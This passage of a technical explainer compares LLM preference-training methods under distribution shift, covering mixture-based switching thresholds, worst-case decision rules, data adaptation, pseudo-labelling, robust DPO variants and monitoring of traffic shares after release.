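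7. After release, keep checking that the kinds of prompts and their shares still match the sample.

### Traffic as a mixture

Most deployments receive some prompts like the training data and some unlike it. Suppose that a share $w$ of prompts comes from the target distribution, that method A leads by $a$ points on the source, and that method B leads by $b$ points on the target. A's expected lead over all traffic is

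$$(1-w)\,a - w\,b,$$

which reaches zero at

$$w^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A is the better choice below $w^*$, and B is better above it. The table applies this to three reversals from the published results. The summary scores are Karouzos and colleagues' win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after source-only training. The other scores are Janiak and colleagues' false acceptance rates at low temperature, with PKU-SafeRLHF as the source.

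| A → B | Target | $a$ | $b$ | Switch to B above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO → PPO | News articles | 45.57 | 1.60 | 97% of prompts |
| KTO → PPO | BeaverTails | 1.6 | 13.2 | 11% of harmful prompts |
| DPO → PPO | DataAdvisor | 4.2 | 2.2 | 66% of harmful prompts |

A developer who expects mostly news articles but a few Reddit posts should therefore choose DPO over PPO, even though PPO scores higher on news. KTO's lead over PPO on Reddit posts is so small that a modest share of news articles cancels it, so PPO is the better choice over KTO even for a developer who expects mostly Reddit posts but some news.

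These thresholds are only as reliable as the leads used to calculate them. PPO's 1.6-point lead on news may be noise, and if the true lead is zero, there is no share at which PPO wins. DPO's lead on Reddit posts is inflated because the PPO run made the model worse at its own task. If a better PPO run trailed by only 4 points there and kept its small lead on news, the threshold would drop to 71%. For DataAdvisor, sampling error in PPO's 2.2-point lead alone gives a threshold range of about 56% to 79%, and at temperature 1 the same calculation gives 90%. The KTO threshold hardly changes with temperature (10% instead of 11%), so that result is safer to act on.

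The same calculation can account for how bad each harmful answer is. If a harmful answer to a DataAdvisor-style request is twice as bad as one to a PKU-SafeRLHF request, $b$ gets twice the weight and the threshold falls from 66% to 49%.

With three kinds of harmful requests, PPO has a lower false acceptance rate than DPO when

$$2.2\,d > 4.2\,p + 5.4\,b',$$

where $d$, $p$ and $b'$ are the shares that resemble DataAdvisor, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. If no requests resemble BeaverTails, this gives the 66% from the table. If none resemble PKU-SafeRLHF, it gives 71%. So PPO needs about two thirds of the harmful traffic to look like DataAdvisor, whatever the rest looks like.

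### Choosing by average or by worst case

The mixture calculation needs the shares. A developer who doesn't know them might prefer the method whose worst score is highest. Here are both rules applied to the source-only summary scores, along with a third that looks at how far each method falls behind the best one on either dataset:

| | Average, half Reddit and half news | Worst score | Largest shortfall behind the best method |
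|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.0 | 58.1 | 1.6 |
| KTO | 66.1 | 51.1 | 8.8 |
| GRPO | 60.7 | 58.8 | 27.3 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| ORPO | 48.1 | 35.3 | 28.9 |

GRPO has the highest worst score, but only by 0.7 points, and its average is 13 points lower. The worst-score rule does badly here because news summaries were harder for this model from the start. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the news scores, and a 27-point difference on Reddit posts has no effect. The shortfall rule compares methods within each dataset, so a hard dataset doesn't dominate the result, and DPO ranks first.

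The two rules can also lead to different choices for a good reason. Suppose 80% of harmful requests resemble DataAdvisor and the rest resemble PKU-SafeRLHF. PPO's false acceptance rate is then 1.5% on average and DPO's is 2.5%, so PPO is better by that rule. But PPO answers 6.1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF requests harmfully, while DPO answers at most 2.6% of either kind harmfully, so DPO is better in the worst case. If the PKU-SafeRLHF requests come from one group of users, say teenagers on a school account, that group doesn't benefit from PPO's better handling of other people's requests. The worst-case rule is right when one group's gain can't compensate for another's harm, or when the shares of each kind of request could change suddenly.

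A developer who knows the shares only roughly needs to check only the two ends of the plausible range, because the expected rate is linear in the share. If the DataAdvisor share lies between 50% and 80%, DPO's rate is at most 2.5% and PPO's could be as high as 3.3%. A cautious developer would choose DPO, and one who was confident that the share is 80% would choose PPO.

### Adapting the data

Instead of picking the method that transfers best, a developer can give the model some training on the target. This doesn't require human judgments of target answers. Karouzos and colleagues tried several kinds of SFT data with Llama-3.1-8B, before any preference training:

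| SFT data | Reddit posts | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| News highlights | 66.20 | 54.90 | 11.30 |
| Both | 61.56 | 57.31 | 4.25 |
| News summaries by Llama-3.3-70B | 95.70 | 83.37 | 12.33 |

Mixing the two human datasets for SFT raised the news score by 21 points without lowering the score on Reddit posts. This is probably the best thing to try first, because many organisations already have example answers of the target kind, such as their staff's old reports or replies. It can also make the choice of method easier, because DPO on Reddit judgments scored highest on both datasets after mixed SFT, so the 97% threshold no longer matters. With OLMo-3-7B, though, mixed SFT hardly helped until DPO followed.

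The order of training mattered when the two datasets were used in sequence. SFT on news and then on Reddit posts gave 56.40% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.22%. This is surprising, since a model usually does best on whatever it learned last. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news damaged the general summarising skill the model had learned from Reddit. Each result comes from a single run. Mixing the datasets avoids the problem.

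Pseudo-labelling, the last row of the table, has by far the highest score. It also needs fairly little synthetic data. With 10% of the data, SFT scored 83.68% on news, KTO 84.38% and ORPO 82.58%, all slightly above their scores with the full set. Only DPO scored lower, by about 1.5 points.

Pseudo-labelling reduces variety. On the embedding measure of diversity, SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored 0.07 or 0.08 after pseudo-labelling, compared with 0.46 for the SFT model trained on Reddit summaries. The models had also picked up the larger model's patterns, such as the stock template, which the larger model uses about as often (10.5%) as the DPO model does. PPO and GRPO ended at 0.22 and 0.25. Since both started from the pseudo-labelled SFT model, which scored 0.07, reinforcement learning seems to have restored some variety. GRPO still won 80.19% of comparisons on news, so it looks like a good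 compromise for a product where users ask for several versions. Mixed SFT scored higher on diversity than any of these, at 0.31, but still well below 0.46.

Further training on good data can also undo earlier gains. In the safety test, SFT on pseudo-labelled refusals brought OLMo-3-7B to 99.78% on cybercrime and 95.64% on violence. DPO on pairs from the same synthetic data then lowered these scores to 74.52% and 63.14%. KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. A developer who tested only the final model would see a mediocre safety score and might blame the data, so it helps to score the model after every stage.

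Pseudo-labelling also assumes that the stronger model ranks answers as the users would. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Preferred and rejected answers produce distinguishable patterns of activity inside a language model, but in aligned models this distinction disappears when the target preferences differ from those the model was aligned to. Galatolo instead has people label at most 500 pairs, trains a simple classifier on the model's activity for those pairs, and uses the classifier to label 50,000 or more. This consistently beat training on the human-labelled pairs directly, and in most settings it was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. For users with unusual preferences, a few hundred of their own labels may be more useful than labels from a stronger model.

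### Does adaptation matter more than the optimiser?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the optimiser. Their summary results for Llama don't support this when pseudo-labelling is excluded. Changing the SFT data (Reddit, news or both) moved a given optimiser's news score by 2 points (PPO) to 22 points (ORPO). Changing the optimiser while keeping the SFT data fixed moved it by 7 to 24 points, so if anything the optimiser mattered slightly more.

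The claim therefore depends on pseudo-labelling, which raised the news scores of DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO by 20 to 47 points over source-only training. Its training data nearly matches the metric, because the worse summary in each synthetic pair is the dataset's own reference, and the judge, GPT-5-nano, scores every model against references of the same kind. When Karouzos and colleagues checked a sample of the synthetic pairs with GPT-5-nano, it preferred the larger model's summary 96.5% of the time. A small model that imitated the larger one perfectly could therefore score about 96% on news, whether or not newspaper readers would like its summaries. The other methods learned from people's judgments of Reddit summaries, which match the metric less closely.

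Because synthetic summaries of Reddit posts helped much less on news, Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of pseudo-labelling to its using the right domain. But the scores on Reddit posts point to another explanation:

| Training | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on synthetic Reddit summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 |
| SFT on synthetic news summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| DPO on synthetic Reddit pairs | 90.52 | 62.88 |
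| DPO on synthetic news pairs | 95.79 | 78.50 |

The models trained on synthetic news summaries did better even on Reddit posts, by 23 points for SFT. If matching the domain were the main benefit, the Reddit-trained models should have won there. These runs happen to cover both directions of transfer, so the earlier formula for the matching bonus applies:

$$m_{\text{SFT}} = \tfrac12(72.41+83.37-44.15-95.70) = 8.0, \qquad m_{\text{DPO}} = \tfrac12(90.52+78.50-62.88-95.79) = 5.2.$$

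The news-trained DPO model beat the Reddit-trained one by 15.62 points on news. About 5 of those points come from training and testing on the same kind of text, and about 10 from news being better training data overall. In log-odds, a fairer measure for scores close to 100%, the benefit of matching the training data to the test disappears for both methods. The larger number of news examples doesn't explain the news data's overall advantage, since SFT on 10% of them still reached 92.75% on Reddit posts. Perhaps training on summaries of longer articles gives the model a fuller style that the judge rates highly on any kind of text.

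Pseudo-labelling is still a sensible choice if the larger model writes better summaries than the newspaper's highlights, which it may well do. But pseudo-labelling's lead needs a check that doesn't use the same references and judge. A developer could ask people who read the news to compare the pseudo-labelled model's summaries with those of the DPO model that had mixed SFT, and count factual errors in both.

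On OLMo, DPO undid the safety benefit of the synthetic data, but KTO and ORPO kept it, which is another reason to consider the choice of optimisation method.

### Training for the worst case in advance

Adaptation needs some examples from the target. Distributionally robust optimisation tries to prepare a model for a shift without them. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to DPO. Ordinary DPO minimises its average loss on the training records. The robust version minimises the average loss under the least favourable distribution within some distance $\rho$ of them:

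$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a preference record, $\ell_\theta$ its DPO loss, $\hat P$ the training data and $D$ a measure of distance between distributions. The inner maximum is very hard to compute exactly for a language model, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues approximate it for each of two distances.

If $D$ is KL divergence, the worst case gives more weight to records with a high loss:

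$$w_i \propto \exp\!\big((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau\big),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and a small $\tau$ makes the reweighting stronger. Take ten records, nine with a loss of 0.3 and one with a loss of 1.3. The last record normally has 10% of the weight. At $\tau=1$ it has 23%, and at $\tau=0.5$ it has 45%. This helps if the target has many records like that one. But the method can only reweight records that already exist. If the training data contains no news articles, no choice of $\tau$ will add any. A high loss can also mean that the rater made a mistake, and then the mistake gets the extra weight.

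The other distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the records to turn one distribution into the other. It allows records that aren't in the data, as long as they are close to ones that are. The approximation adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \lVert\nabla_z\ell_\theta(z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

The penalty is large when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot. Words can't change by small amounts, so the penalty uses the gradient with respect to their embeddings. It probably protects against rewording, but the difference between a question about pumps and one about sauces is much larger. The method also needs two gradient computations per step, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues left it out of their 8-billion-parameter experiments for lack of compute.

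The clearest experiment used GPT-2 trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, and gradually changed the test preferences towards angry text. Plain DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones, and both robust versions of DPO did better than it as the test preferences moved further away. This is the expected trade-off, in which robustness lowers performance if no shift occurs.

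Their largest gains came on public benchmarks after training on answers that a reward model had scored. *TPO*, the later paper on robust DPO, also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers scored by that reward model and reported the same benchmarks, which allows a rough check. MuSR tests reasoning over several steps in short stories such as murder mysteries:

| | IFEval | Hard MATH problems | MuSR |
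|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| KL version, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | 75% | 22% | 36% |
| Plain DPO, *TPO* | 75.4% | 19.5% | 38.0% |

The plain DPO model in *TPO* scores almost the same as the robust model of Xu, Vemuri and colleagues. It solves 19.5% of the problems, while their own plain model solves 3%. The two papers' training differed, but a gap this large suggests that something went wrong in the weaker run. Much of the robust model's apparent benefit on these two benchmarks may come from that weak baseline, and on MuSR the robust model was worse.

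*TPO* also compared the Wasserstein version with plain DPO under its artificial shifts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Wasserstein version ranked more pairs correctly under every shift, by 1 to 2 points. On Llama-3.2-1B, its average accuracy was lower under every shift, though only negligibly under synonym substitution. Whether it beat plain DPO therefore depended on the base model, as in many other comparisons.

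*TPO*'s method sets a separate radius for each kind of shift (group, prompt and preference). For preferences, the radius is the share of labels that might be wrong. At 5%, training targets an implicit-reward lead of $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.9$ for the better answer instead of increasing the lead without limit. Separate radii are easier to interpret than a single one, but someone still has to choose all three.

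Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that guarding against every shift at once trains the model for prompts and answers that will almost never occur, which slows its progress on those that will. Their method guards only against errors in the preference judgments. If the recorded probability that raters prefer an answer is $q$, the method allows the true probability to differ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. At $\rho=0.1$, a recorded preference of 70% could really be about 55%, so the model shouldn't become very confident about it. The allowance is zero when the recorded preference is unanimous. Ordinary yes-or-no labels record every preference that way, so with them the method is identical to plain DPO.

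One test of the robust method used a task from a maternal health programme, in which the model writes rules for deciding whom health workers should call. With clean training labels, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the robust method 35.3%. With noise that flipped preferences 30% of the time, plain DPO won 45.0% and the robust method 63.9%. The robust method's win rate was therefore about 19 points higher with the noise and 20 points lower without it. If both results held for a new deployment, the robust method would be the better choice only if the chance of such noise were about 50% or higher.

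A developer has to choose the distance and the radius in advance, and the source data can't guide the choice because a larger radius normally looks worse on the source. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the shift a model is protected against depends on the whole set of allowed distributions, not only its size. Choosing well requires some idea of the target, and a developer who has that can often collect a few hundred target prompts and adapt to them directly. Robust DPO makes most sense when the developer expects noisy judgments or a changing mix of users who are already in the data.

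### After release

A choice based on shares can become wrong when the shares change, so a developer can use the thresholds to monitor them. Suppose a company chose KTO over PPO because few of the harmful requests it received resembled BeaverTails. If 60 of a later sample of 400 harmful requests do, the share is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 11.5% to 18.5%. The whole interval is above the 11% threshold, so the company should switch methods or retrain.

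Prompts that resemble none of the test sets are harder to deal with, because no method has a score on them. One way to find them is to compare each new prompt's embedding with those of the test prompts and have someone read a sample of the ones with no close match. They don't always require action. If the chosen method leads by $L$ points on familiar prompts, the most another method could gain on the new kind is 100 points, so the new kind can't change the choice until its share exceeds

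$$\frac{L}{L+100}.$$

The limit is 4.8% for a 5-point lead and about 2% for a 2-point lead. It assumes that errors are equally harmful on every kind of prompt. If the new prompts ask for medical doses or access to a bank account, a much smaller share is enough reason to test again.
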